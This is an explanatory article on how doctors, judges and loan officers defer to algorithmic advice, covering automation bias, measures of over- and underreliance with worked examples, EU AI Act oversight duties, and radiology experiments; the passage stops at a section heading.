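# How reviewers defer to algorithmic advice in high-stakes decisions, and how time pressure and training change it

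## What does it mean to defer to an algorithm's advice?

Deference to algorithmic advice is the extent to which a reviewer's decision moves towards an algorithm's advice, which may be a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommended action. The reviewer is the person who makes or signs the final decision. Doctors, judges, loan officers and caseworkers now make many decisions using such advice, and they remain responsible for the result. Psychologists, medical researchers and economists study how far reviewers follow the advice, whether they follow it in the right cases, and how deadlines, workload, training and screen design affect both.

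For example, software suggests a category for a mammogram on the scale radiologists use for breast findings. A radiologist reads the mammogram and decides whether the woman has a biopsy or waits until her next screening. Missing a cancer delays treatment, perhaps by years, while calling a harmless spot suspicious puts a healthy woman through a needle biopsy and weeks of worry.

A judge in an American court decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm uses the defendant's age and record to produce a risk score, often from 1 to 6, that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. A defendant who is mistakenly released can commit another crime or miss the trial. Mistaken detention takes away weeks of a person's liberty and often their job. Nobody can observe this second error, because a person in jail has no chance to turn up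 for court on time.

A loan officer has an application and an algorithm's recommendation to approve or decline it, usually with a credit score. If the officer approves a loan that should have been declined, the lender loses money and the borrower is left with a debt they cannot pay, while wrongly declining one loses the lender a customer and means the applicant misses out on a house or a business.

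In each case the reviewer has an opinion, or would have formed one without the advice. Deference makes a difference only when that opinion and the advice differ, and the research is about what happens then.

### The terms

Reviewers defer to an algorithm when they move their decision toward its advice, whether or not the advice is right. A judge who meant to release a defendant but orders detention after seeing a high risk score has deferred. Overreliance is following wrong advice, as when a radiologist clears a malignant tumour because the software classified it as benign. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice when one's own judgement is wrong, as when a loan officer refuses a sound borrower on a hunch despite a good score. Both errors harm people, and reducing one can increase the other. For example, a warning that makes radiologists doubt every output will protect some patients from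 the software's mistakes, but it will also lead radiologists to reject correct advice about others.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from aviation, where *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads reviewers to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss things the system did not flag (errors of omission). *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) applies both types of error to clinical work, where a psychologist can accept a wrong diagnosis despite contrary information about the client, or fail to act because no prompt appeared.

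Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm err. A loan officer who has seen a credit score fail to predict one bankruptcy may then give it less weight than she would give a colleague with the same record. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. The officer moves further towards an estimate of default risk when she thinks a model produced it than when she thinks a colleague did. An experimenter can test for both by showing people identical advice under two labels, without knowing whether the advice is correct, whereas testing for overreliance or underreliance requires a right answer to compare with.

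Complementarity means that a reviewer and an algorithm do better together than either does alone, as when a radiologist and her software each catch tumours that the other misses. It requires more than people improving with help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a 2024 trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors scored 74% without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and 76% with access to it. The model alone scored 92%, so doctors with access gained little of what it could have added.

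### Where the research came from

Engineers and psychologists first encountered these problems in aircraft. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the "misuse" of automation (overreliance) from its "disuse" (neglect). Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of computerised cockpits in simulated flights where they could make errors of omission and commission.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on work done in the 1990s, describes a laboratory experiment from the same research programme. In it, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce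 six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

Yet the aid helped overall. People with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for people without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on more than roughly a fifth of events, they would have done worse than people without one. Counting the wrong directives people followed is therefore not enough to judge whether they should have had the aid.

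The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, which they put at about 81% when it was 94%. They followed it over instruments they knew to be accurate. They were undergraduates using a joystick with nothing at stake, so the effect may not be the same size in a hospital or a court. But the experiment does show that a person can doubt a system in general and still follow it in a particular case.

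One explanation is attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention, and they argued that automation bias depends on similar processes. Automation bias occurred in novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams, and they concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. This strong conclusion rests on studies that predate today's AI systems and the training courses that now accompany them.

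Another line of research began with advice between people. In psychology's judge-advisor experiments, a participant, called the judge, estimates a quantity, hears another person's estimate and gives a final answer. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the participant moved towards the advice divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Participants typically moved towards the advice, but less than would have made their answers most accurate. Later experimenters replaced the human adviser with an algorithm and kept the rest of the design.

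People followed advice too much in the cockpit studies and too little in the judge-advisor studies. The set-up probably explains part of the difference. The student pilots were busy, and the aid alerted them to an event before they had formed a view of it. The judges in the psychology experiments had only one task, and they committed to an estimate before hearing anyone else's.

### Advice before or after judgement

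In an advice-first workflow, the reviewer sees the advice before deciding. In a judgement-first workflow, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the advice, then makes the final decision. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) illustrates the difference with an invented case.

A junior doctor in a busy emergency department examines a patient with chest pain. She takes a history, orders a heart tracing and blood tests, and then consults an AI system, following the department's guideline. She believes the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of condition B, and 11% for conditions C to J combined. Condition A fits the symptoms fairly well, so she diagnoses A and starts treating it. The patient actually has condition E, and the treatment for A is very risky for patients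 with E.

This is advice-first and counts as overreliance by the definition above, though it is hard to say what the doctor did wrong. If the percentages are accurate, about 24 of every 100 patients with this output have something other than A. A doctor who always follows the advice will be wrong about those 24, and she can do better only if she can tell which ones they are. Holm and colleagues argue that even conscientious doctors will predictably act on wrong advice in such conditions, and that most of them will not be negligent. They suggest that, to a junior doctor, overruling the system may feel like overruling a senior colleague on the phone.

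The same doctor could instead write down her own diagnosis before she opens the system. If she writes E, the output contradicts her diagnosis, which gives her a reason to repeat a test or call a cardiologist before she treats the patient. If she writes A, the output matches her diagnosis, and the patient gets the same wrong treatment from a more confident doctor. Writing the diagnosis first can also do harm. If another patient does have A but the doctor has already written B, she may stick with B despite the system's correct advice. Writing the note also takes time, which the department has little of.

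Sánchez favours something close to judgement-first. He describes a continuum between two ways of using an algorithm. At one end, a clinician forms hypotheses, treats the algorithm's output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement with it. At the other, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician resolves any disagreement by deferring to it. He says nobody has shown that either approach affects patients' outcomes.

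The judgement-first workflow also helps researchers, because it records what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice. In an advice-first workflow, researchers can learn what reviewers would have decided alone only by having some of them decide similar cases without the advice.

### Why a person stays in the decision

Even when a model can score 92% where doctors with access to it score 76%, one reason to keep a human reviewer is responsibility. Sánchez observes that an identified, licensed clinician is accountable for an unassisted diagnosis, whereas accountability for algorithmic support is spread across developers, deployers and users. A reviewer's signature identifies one person who is answerable for the decision and, in medicine, subject to malpractice liability. Holm and colleagues see a difficulty with this, because although the junior doctor in one sense made the decision, her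 employer had told her to use the system and have confidence in it, and had given her little time to do anything else.

Reviewers may also have information that the system lacks. Holm and colleagues describe an algorithm that estimated the risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia and classed those with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals routinely sent asthma patients to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances. The algorithm detected their good survival rate but not the reason for it, which a doctor on the ward would know. Similarly, a judge may hear that a defendant's sister will drive him to court, and a loan officer may learn that last year's low income was due to parental leave.

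This argument works only if reviewers can tell when their extra knowledge matters. A reviewer who departs from a more accurate algorithm's advice more or less at random makes the decisions worse.

The law often requires a person to be involved in the decision too. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Official guidance that Holm and colleagues quote adds that the human involvement must be meaningful, so the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A loan officer who confirms every recommendation without reading it is unlikely to meet this standard.

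### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further and mentions automation bias by name. Its rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out in its current form, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also supply it in a way that enables those people, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

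- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much ("automation bias");
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer" in the Act) has a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

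The duty on bias is only to enable awareness of it, which will not prevent much if Parasuraman and Manzey were right about the limits of instructions. Article 14 names overreliance but does not mention the rejection of good advice. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so a bank or hospital could give a well-trained overseer only thirty seconds to review each one.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in *Annex III* of the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness, scoring the risk of re-offending for law enforcement, and helping judicial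 authorities to interpret facts and apply the law. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market before the rules apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission can also limit the requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety rules protect people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

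## How is deference measured, and how much of it is right?

Article 14 mentions over-relying on an algorithm's output but does not define how much reliance is too much. To judge that, researchers need to know how far reviewers moved towards the advice and how far they should have moved. The right distance depends on how accurate the reviewer and the algorithm are, so it changes when a deadline makes the reviewer less accurate.

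### When the advice is a number

A pathologist looks at a tissue image and estimates that 20% of the cells are tumour cells. The software's estimate is 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has covered half the distance between her first estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.5:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If she goes past the advice to 45%, her weight is 25/20, or 1.25. If she moves away from it to 15%, perhaps because she thinks the software overcounts, her weight is −0.25. When the software also estimates 20%, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is undefined and nobody can tell whether she deferred.

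Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, an experiment in which pathologists did this task, note that researchers often replace weights below 0 with 0 and weights above 1 with 1. This can hide how far people really moved. They used a normalised form instead:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This measure always lies between 0 and 1, and it equals the ordinary weight when the final estimate falls between the initial estimate and the advice. But it ignores direction, so the pathologist who moved away from the advice, from 20% to 15%, scores 5/30, or 0.17, as if she had moved a sixth of the way towards it.

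Random variation in the estimates also affects the normalised form. The pathologists in this experiment gave their unaided estimates two weeks before their assisted ones, and few people would give the same estimate twice. Someone whose estimate drifts from 20% to 26% for no reason scores 0.30 if the advice was 40% and 0.27 if it was 10%. A score above 0 therefore doesn't show that the advice had any effect, and a deadline that made estimates more erratic could change the score without changing deference.

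### The best weight

According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move their estimates about 30% of the way towards advice, while rational use generally means moving about 50%. Moving 50% is best only when the reviewer and the algorithm are equally accurate.

Suppose that both estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, and that their errors are independent. The reviewer gives the algorithm a weight of w and her own estimate a weight of 1 − w. The variance of her final error (the square of its standard deviation) is then:

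(1 − w)² × reviewer variance + w² × algorithm variance

To find the weight that makes this smallest, take the derivative with respect to w and set it to zero. The result is:

best weight = reviewer variance / (reviewer variance + algorithm variance)

If the pathologist's errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the software's have a standard deviation of 10, the best weight for her to give the software's estimate is 225/325, or 0.69. If a deadline raises her standard deviation to 20, the best weight rises to 400/500, or 0.80. She should defer more under the deadline because she has become less accurate, even though the software hasn't changed. The table gives the standard deviation of her final error at different weights.

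| Weight on the advice | No deadline (reviewer's own: 15) | Deadline (reviewer's own: 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| Best (0.69 or 0.80) | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| 1 (copies it) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At the typical weight of 0.3, she does worse than if she had copied the software, even with no deadline. At 0.5, she does better than the software without a deadline but worse with one.

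### When the advice is a yes or no

A judge who means to release a defendant and receives advice to detain him cannot move halfway. For decisions like this, researchers count how often reviewers change their answer. Some of the usual measures, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, set out as formulas, use only the cases where the reviewer's first answer differed from the advice:

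- **Switch rate:** the share of all these disagreements in which the reviewer switched to the advice.
- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** the share of disagreements with right advice in which the reviewer switched to it.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** the share of disagreements with wrong advice in which the reviewer kept her own right answer.

The overreliance rate has a different denominator. It is usually the share of all cases with wrong advice in which the final decision matches the advice.

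Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). They left out cases where the reviewer and the algorithm agreed from the start, because the reviewer's final answer could then have come from either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats a score of 1 on both measures as the optimum, meaning that when the two disagree, the reviewer adopts the algorithm's answer every time her own is wrong and keeps her own every time it is right.

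Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach this in practice, because some of an algorithm's errors are random and have no pattern to spot. If all its errors were random, they argue, a reviewer should always follow the algorithm when it is better than her on average, and never when it is worse.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose an algorithm is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer is right in 80, with independent errors. Both are right in 72 cases and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, and the algorithm is right in 18 of those. The reviewer switches to the algorithm's answer in 12 of the 18, and in 5 of the 8 where she was right. She ends with 72 + 12 + 3 = 87 right answers, more than her own 80 but fewer than the algorithm's 90.

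Her RAIR is 67% and her RSR is 38%. She switched in 67% of the disagreements where the advice was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, so she could hardly tell good advice from bad. She would have done better to switch every time. To beat the algorithm, she would have to switch more selectively. For example, if she still switched in the 12 cases where doing so corrected her answer, but in only 1 of the 8 where the advice was wrong, she would get 91 right.

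Suppose a deadline cuts her unaided accuracy to 65, but she is still as likely to switch in each kind of disagreement. Some of the figures include fractions because they are averages.

| Per 100 cases | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right before advice | 80 | 65 |
| Disagreements | 26 | 38 |
| Disagreements where the algorithm is right | 18 (69%) | 31.5 (83%) |
| Switches to the advice | 17 | 25 |
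| Final decisions that match the advice | 91 | 87 |
| Final decisions that are right | 87 | 82 |

The reviewer should defer more under the deadline, because her disagreements with the algorithm are now more likely to be her own mistakes. She also switches 25 times instead of 17, but only because she disagrees with the algorithm more often. Counting switches per 100 cases would suggest that the deadline made her more deferential, while counting final decisions that match the advice would suggest that it made her less so. Only RAIR and RSR would show that she was no more willing than before to switch when she disagreed.

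### What breaks the example

The example assumes independent errors, but the same cases may be hard for both a reviewer and an algorithm that use the same scan. At one extreme, the reviewer is also wrong in all 10 cases the algorithm gets wrong. They then disagree in 10 cases, and because the algorithm is right in all of them, rejecting its advice can only add errors. At the other extreme, they are never wrong in the same case. They then disagree in 30 cases, and the reviewer is right in 10 of them. If she could tell which 10, and followed the algorithm in the other 20, she would get all 100 cases right.

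Shared errors also change the best weight to put on the software's numerical estimates. If the pathologist's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the software's, the best weight without a deadline rises from 0.69 to 0.86. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of 9.8, barely below the software's 10.

The example also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a radiologist finds 100 women's mammograms suspicious and the software calls them all benign. The software is right about 69 of the women, and the other 31 have cancer. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, following the software for all 100 does as much harm as 310 unnecessary biopsies, while sending them all for biopsy leads to only 69. She should therefore reject the advice even though it is usually right. When the software finds a mammogram suspicious and she doesn't, she should usually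 follow it. A single switch rate combines the two situations, and a measure based on accuracy would count most of her sensible refusals as underreliance.

Finally, the example leaves out information that only the reviewer has. Suppose a loan officer knows something decisive in 6 of the 26 disagreements, for example that the applicant has just signed a contract for a better job, and she is right in all 6. The algorithm is right in 18 of the other 20. If she rejects its advice in those 6 cases and follows it in the other 20, she gets 96 cases right, compared with the algorithm's 90.

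However, a reviewer can refuse advice only so often and still be more accurate than the algorithm. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit for yes-or-no decisions in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If an algorithm is 90% accurate, a reviewer must follow it in more than 80% of cases to beat it, no matter how good her judgement is. If she refuses its advice in 20 of 100 cases, she can correct at most 10 errors, so at least 10 refusals replace a right answer with a wrong one. The threshold falls to 40% for an algorithm that is 70% accurate, because there are more errors for her to correct.

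### One reviewer, four overreliance rates

Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments published up to 2025. Ten measured whether final decisions followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, regardless of the reviewer's initial judgment. Another ten used the approach behind RAIR and RSR, and the remaining two measured whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. Thirteen of the 22 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance, so overreliance is probably better documented in the literature.

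Even the overreliance rate depends on the denominator. The reviewer with no deadline, who gave way to wrong advice five times, could have any of these rates:

- 70%, because her final decision matched 7 of the 10 wrong outputs, including two where she had made the same mistake herself;
- 63%, because she gave up 5 of the 8 right answers that she could have lost to wrong advice;
- 19%, because she did this in 5 of 26 disagreements, which is the formula that Raees and Papangelis list;
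- 5%, because she did it in 5 of 100 cases.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 of all 560 assisted estimates. That total includes estimates where the software was right or the pathologist was already wrong. The rate must have been higher for estimates where the pathologist was right and then saw wrong advice.

### Agreement is not deference

Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often final decisions matched the advice. This rate is easy to record, but it includes agreement that the advice didn't cause. The reviewer in the example would match the algorithm in 74 of 100 cases without seeing its advice.

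Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured both agreement and switching. In one task, online workers read short profiles of defendants and predicted who would reoffend, then saw predictions from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. Final answers matched the single adviser 80% of the time and the majority of five advisers 85% of the time, a statistically significant difference. The switch rate rose from 33% to 40%, which was not significant. Tsuchiya and Baba concluded that the higher agreement did not indicate more reliance. They may be right, since a majority of five could have matched people's first answers more often. But each group had fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in switching.

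RAIR and RSR avoid this problem by ignoring cases where the reviewer initially agreed with the algorithm, but some of those cases matter. A doctor may reach a wrong diagnosis and plan another test to be sure, then cancel it when the software makes the same mistake. Neither measure counts the harm this advice does to the patient.

Both measures also require a judgement made before seeing the advice, as did 20 of the 22 experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people who have recorded a first answer may stick to it. The results may therefore not carry over to a hospital or court where people see the advice first.

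Final accuracy can be measured in either workflow, but it is a poor measure of how reviewers use advice. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an algorithm is 70% accurate, a reviewer whose final accuracy is also 70% could have followed it in anywhere from 40% to 100% of cases. Training could therefore change how often reviewers follow advice, and which advice they follow, without changing how many decisions they get right.

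### Experiments with too many wrong answers

A good algorithm makes few errors, so experimenters often add more to have enough to study. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier that was 86% accurate. They chose the reviews so that half of the advice each person saw was wrong, and did not tell people how accurate the classifier was. Among participants who saw the advice without explanations, RAIR was 30%, RSR was 72%, and accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

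The apparent harm from this advice depends on how often it was wrong. If the advice had been right 86% of the time and the same people had switched at the same rates, their accuracy would have risen to about 65%. In every 100 reviews, they would have received right advice after a wrong first answer about 38 times, and switched in 11 of those. They would have received wrong advice after a right first answer about 8 times, and switched in 2. Always following the classifier would have given them 86% accuracy, so their main error would have been underreliance.

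This calculation assumes that the reviews the classifier got wrong were no harder for people than the others. It also assumes that people would have treated a more reliable classifier the same way, though they might well have followed it more. Even so, RAIR and RSR are a better guide to real use than the change in accuracy, because a reader can apply them to a realistic error rate.

The two measures are most useful together. The RSR of 72% means that people switched in 28% of disagreements where the advice was wrong, compared with 30% where it was right. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted this RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people were reluctant to switch in general and barely distinguished good advice from bad.

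### Too much deference, or deference in the wrong cases?

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction in this literature. When people with advice do worse than the algorithm alone, they seem to have deferred too little. Yet researchers often attribute the lost accuracy to overreliance, meaning that people accepted wrong advice. The reviewer in the worked example made both errors, rejecting right advice six times and accepting wrong advice five times.

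Their solution is to judge overreliance by how often someone follows advice they disagree with, rather than by single decisions. They compare this rate with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and maximizes expected payoff, which can treat some errors as worse than others. They then separate two losses, one from following advice too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases.

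In the worked example, someone who could always tell who was right would switch in 18 of the 26 disagreements and get 98 cases right. Limited to the reviewer's 17 switches, that person would get 97. The reviewer got 87, so she lost one case by switching too rarely and ten by switching in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Participants followed the AI too often, which lowered their performance slightly, but following it on the wrong questions lowered it far more. If that is typical, telling people to trust an algorithm less will achieve little unless they also learn when it fails.

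However, the split depends on what the ideal decision-maker could know. The main reanalysis used a very demanding standard, in effect someone who had learned from the experiment's own answers which advice was right. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a less demanding standard. But if nothing in the worked example distinguishes good advice from bad, the best anyone can do is switch in all 26 disagreements and get 90 cases right. The reviewer falls only three cases short of that, entirely because she deferred too little.

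### When there is no single answer to accept

All of these measures need a piece of advice that the reviewer can accept, reject or move towards. A caseworker who asks a chatbot to summarise a file, questions the summary and then has it draft a decision letter has no single moment of acceptance. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, argue that measures of accepting and rejecting break down in this kind of work. They instead estimate the share of steps that the tool saved:

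offloading score = (steps without the tool − steps with it) / steps without the tool

If the caseworker took 6 steps and would have needed 10 on her own, her score is 0.4. The 10 is an estimate from a simulation of how an average person would have done the task.

In a test with 40 software developers, those given one hour for a programming task had an average reliance score of 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those given four hours. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of AI-written code they kept. Padmakumar and colleagues expected time pressure to increase reliance and used the difference in scores to check that their score works, so it would be circular to count that difference as strong evidence that deadlines increase reliance. The score also measures only how much work people hand over, so a caseworker could have a high score and still check an AI-written letter carefully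 before signing it.

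## How far do doctors follow AI advice, and do they add anything to it?

Doctors often accept wrong advice from AI systems and reject advice that would have corrected their mistakes. They can add what they know about the patient, but in several experiments access to a system improved their decisions little or not at all, even when the system was more accurate than most of them. Much of this research involved radiologists, who also provide the best evidence that doctors and software can work well together.

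### Wrong advice on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they were told came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

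The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

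Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than more experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, an error that could lead to unnecessary tests for a healthy woman.

Nobody in this experiment read the mammograms without suggestions. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and the harm alone could be much smaller. The researchers also made up the suggestions. Real software tends to fail on particular kinds of image, and radiologists might learn to recognise these or might find them just as hard. The answers also didn't affect any patient's treatment.

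Most importantly, the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the 40 test mammograms, far more often than a hospital would accept. If inexperienced radiologists used software that was right for 95 of 100 mammograms and behaved as they did here, they would make about 4 errors after wrong suggestions and about 19 after right ones, because their ratings differed from right suggestions a fifth of the time. Most of their errors would then come from rejecting good advice. They would probably trust better software more, which would change both numbers, but the experiment is still only weak evidence that overreliance is the bigger problem in practice.

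Two smaller experiments did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings, with or without the marks.

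Sánchez describes the other experiment, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations while researchers tracked their eyes. Of the cancers that the software failed to flag, readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the software. These misses are errors of omission, like those of the student pilots who missed events their aid didn't announce. The researchers deliberately included many software errors, so this result is also weak evidence of how often such misses happen in a clinic.

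Doctors outside radiology are affected too. Sánchez also reports a trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model made physicians reason less accurately, even though all of them had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training.

### The same advice from a colleague

Doctors may follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine, or just because it is advice. An experiment published in 2021 separated these explanations. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, on Springer Nature Communities, describes how the researchers showed chest X-rays and diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine. They labelled the advice as coming from either an AI system or a human radiologist.

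Wrong advice misled both groups of doctors, whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a person. It affected the internal and emergency doctors more because they had less expertise in reading X-rays. A hospital therefore wouldn't solve the problem by replacing AI advice with advice from a colleague who makes the same mistakes.

Consulting a real colleague differs from the experiment. The researchers point out that doctors usually review the case themselves before asking a colleague, and then discuss it. Software is harder to question, and a doctor who sees its answer first may look only for signs that confirm it.

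### Radiologists who give software too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite error in an experiment they first reported in 2023. They paid 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with the AI's probabilities of various conditions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the assessments with the combined opinion of five senior radiologists.

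The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their own probability estimates towards the AI's. Their assessments improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their assessments, which shows that they could use information the AI lacked.

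Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes: they gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both came partly from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight could not have cancelled the benefit by itself, because moving even part of the way towards useful advice helps. The pathologist in the earlier example improved when she moved only 30% of the way. But treating shared evidence as independent can make a doctor's judgements less accurate.

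Suppose that half of all patients like this one have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and estimates a 70% chance of it. The AI also gives 70%. If the two had independent evidence, she could multiply the odds:

(70/30) × (70/30) = 5.4, or a probability of 84%

But if the AI has only detected the same shadow, its prediction adds no new information and she should stay at 70%. If she makes both mistakes, treating the AI as independent but giving it only half its weight (in the formula, the square root of its odds), she reaches 78%. She is then too sure of the diagnosis, even though she gave the AI less weight than independent evidence deserves.

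*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment, again found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight when updating their beliefs.

AI advice may also lead radiologists to neglect what they could add from a patient's history. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examined how radiologists use that history when they also see an AI prediction. A better reading of the image makes the history less important, so it is rational to rely on it somewhat less, but the radiologists reduced their reliance about 2.6 times as much as the researchers' model justified. They kept working on the cases but engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. The loss was largest in cases where the history should have helped most.

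This can be true even though it seems to conflict with the finding that radiologists underweight AI. A radiologist can move too little towards a good AI prediction about the image while also neglecting a note that the patient had surgery last week. Showing her the AI's answer can therefore reduce the value of information that she has and the AI lacks.

### Software in daily use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to study radiologists' decisions when patients' treatment depends on them. It covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that kills many untreated patients. A large American health system introduced software that flags suspected clots, moves those scans to the front of the queue and marks the suspicious region.

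The 389 radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's flags, and with 97% of its findings that there was no clot. They rejected 30% of flags in the first year but only 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or may have become less careful.

The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether radiologists defer too much or too little, because the right rate depends on the software's accuracy. A meta-analysis the paper cites found that such software detects 88% of clots on average and wrongly flags 14% of scans without one. If 15 of 100 patients have a clot, software with this accuracy flags about 13 real clots and 12 false ones. Radiologists who accept 84% of those flags defer too much, because they accept at least 8 false alarms. If better software wrongly flags only 1% of clot-free scans, it raises about one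 false alarm. Radiologists who still reject 16% of the flags then defer too little, because they dismiss at least one real clot.

Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Unless they had very different patients, they can't all have been close to the right rate.

The records also include cases where radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't flagged. For 54% of the patients who had another scan within 30 days, the software and the radiologist agreed that the later scan showed no clot. Either the first diagnosis was wrong or the clot had gone by then, perhaps because of treatment, so this doesn't show whether the radiologists were right to overrule the software.

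### Physicians with a language model

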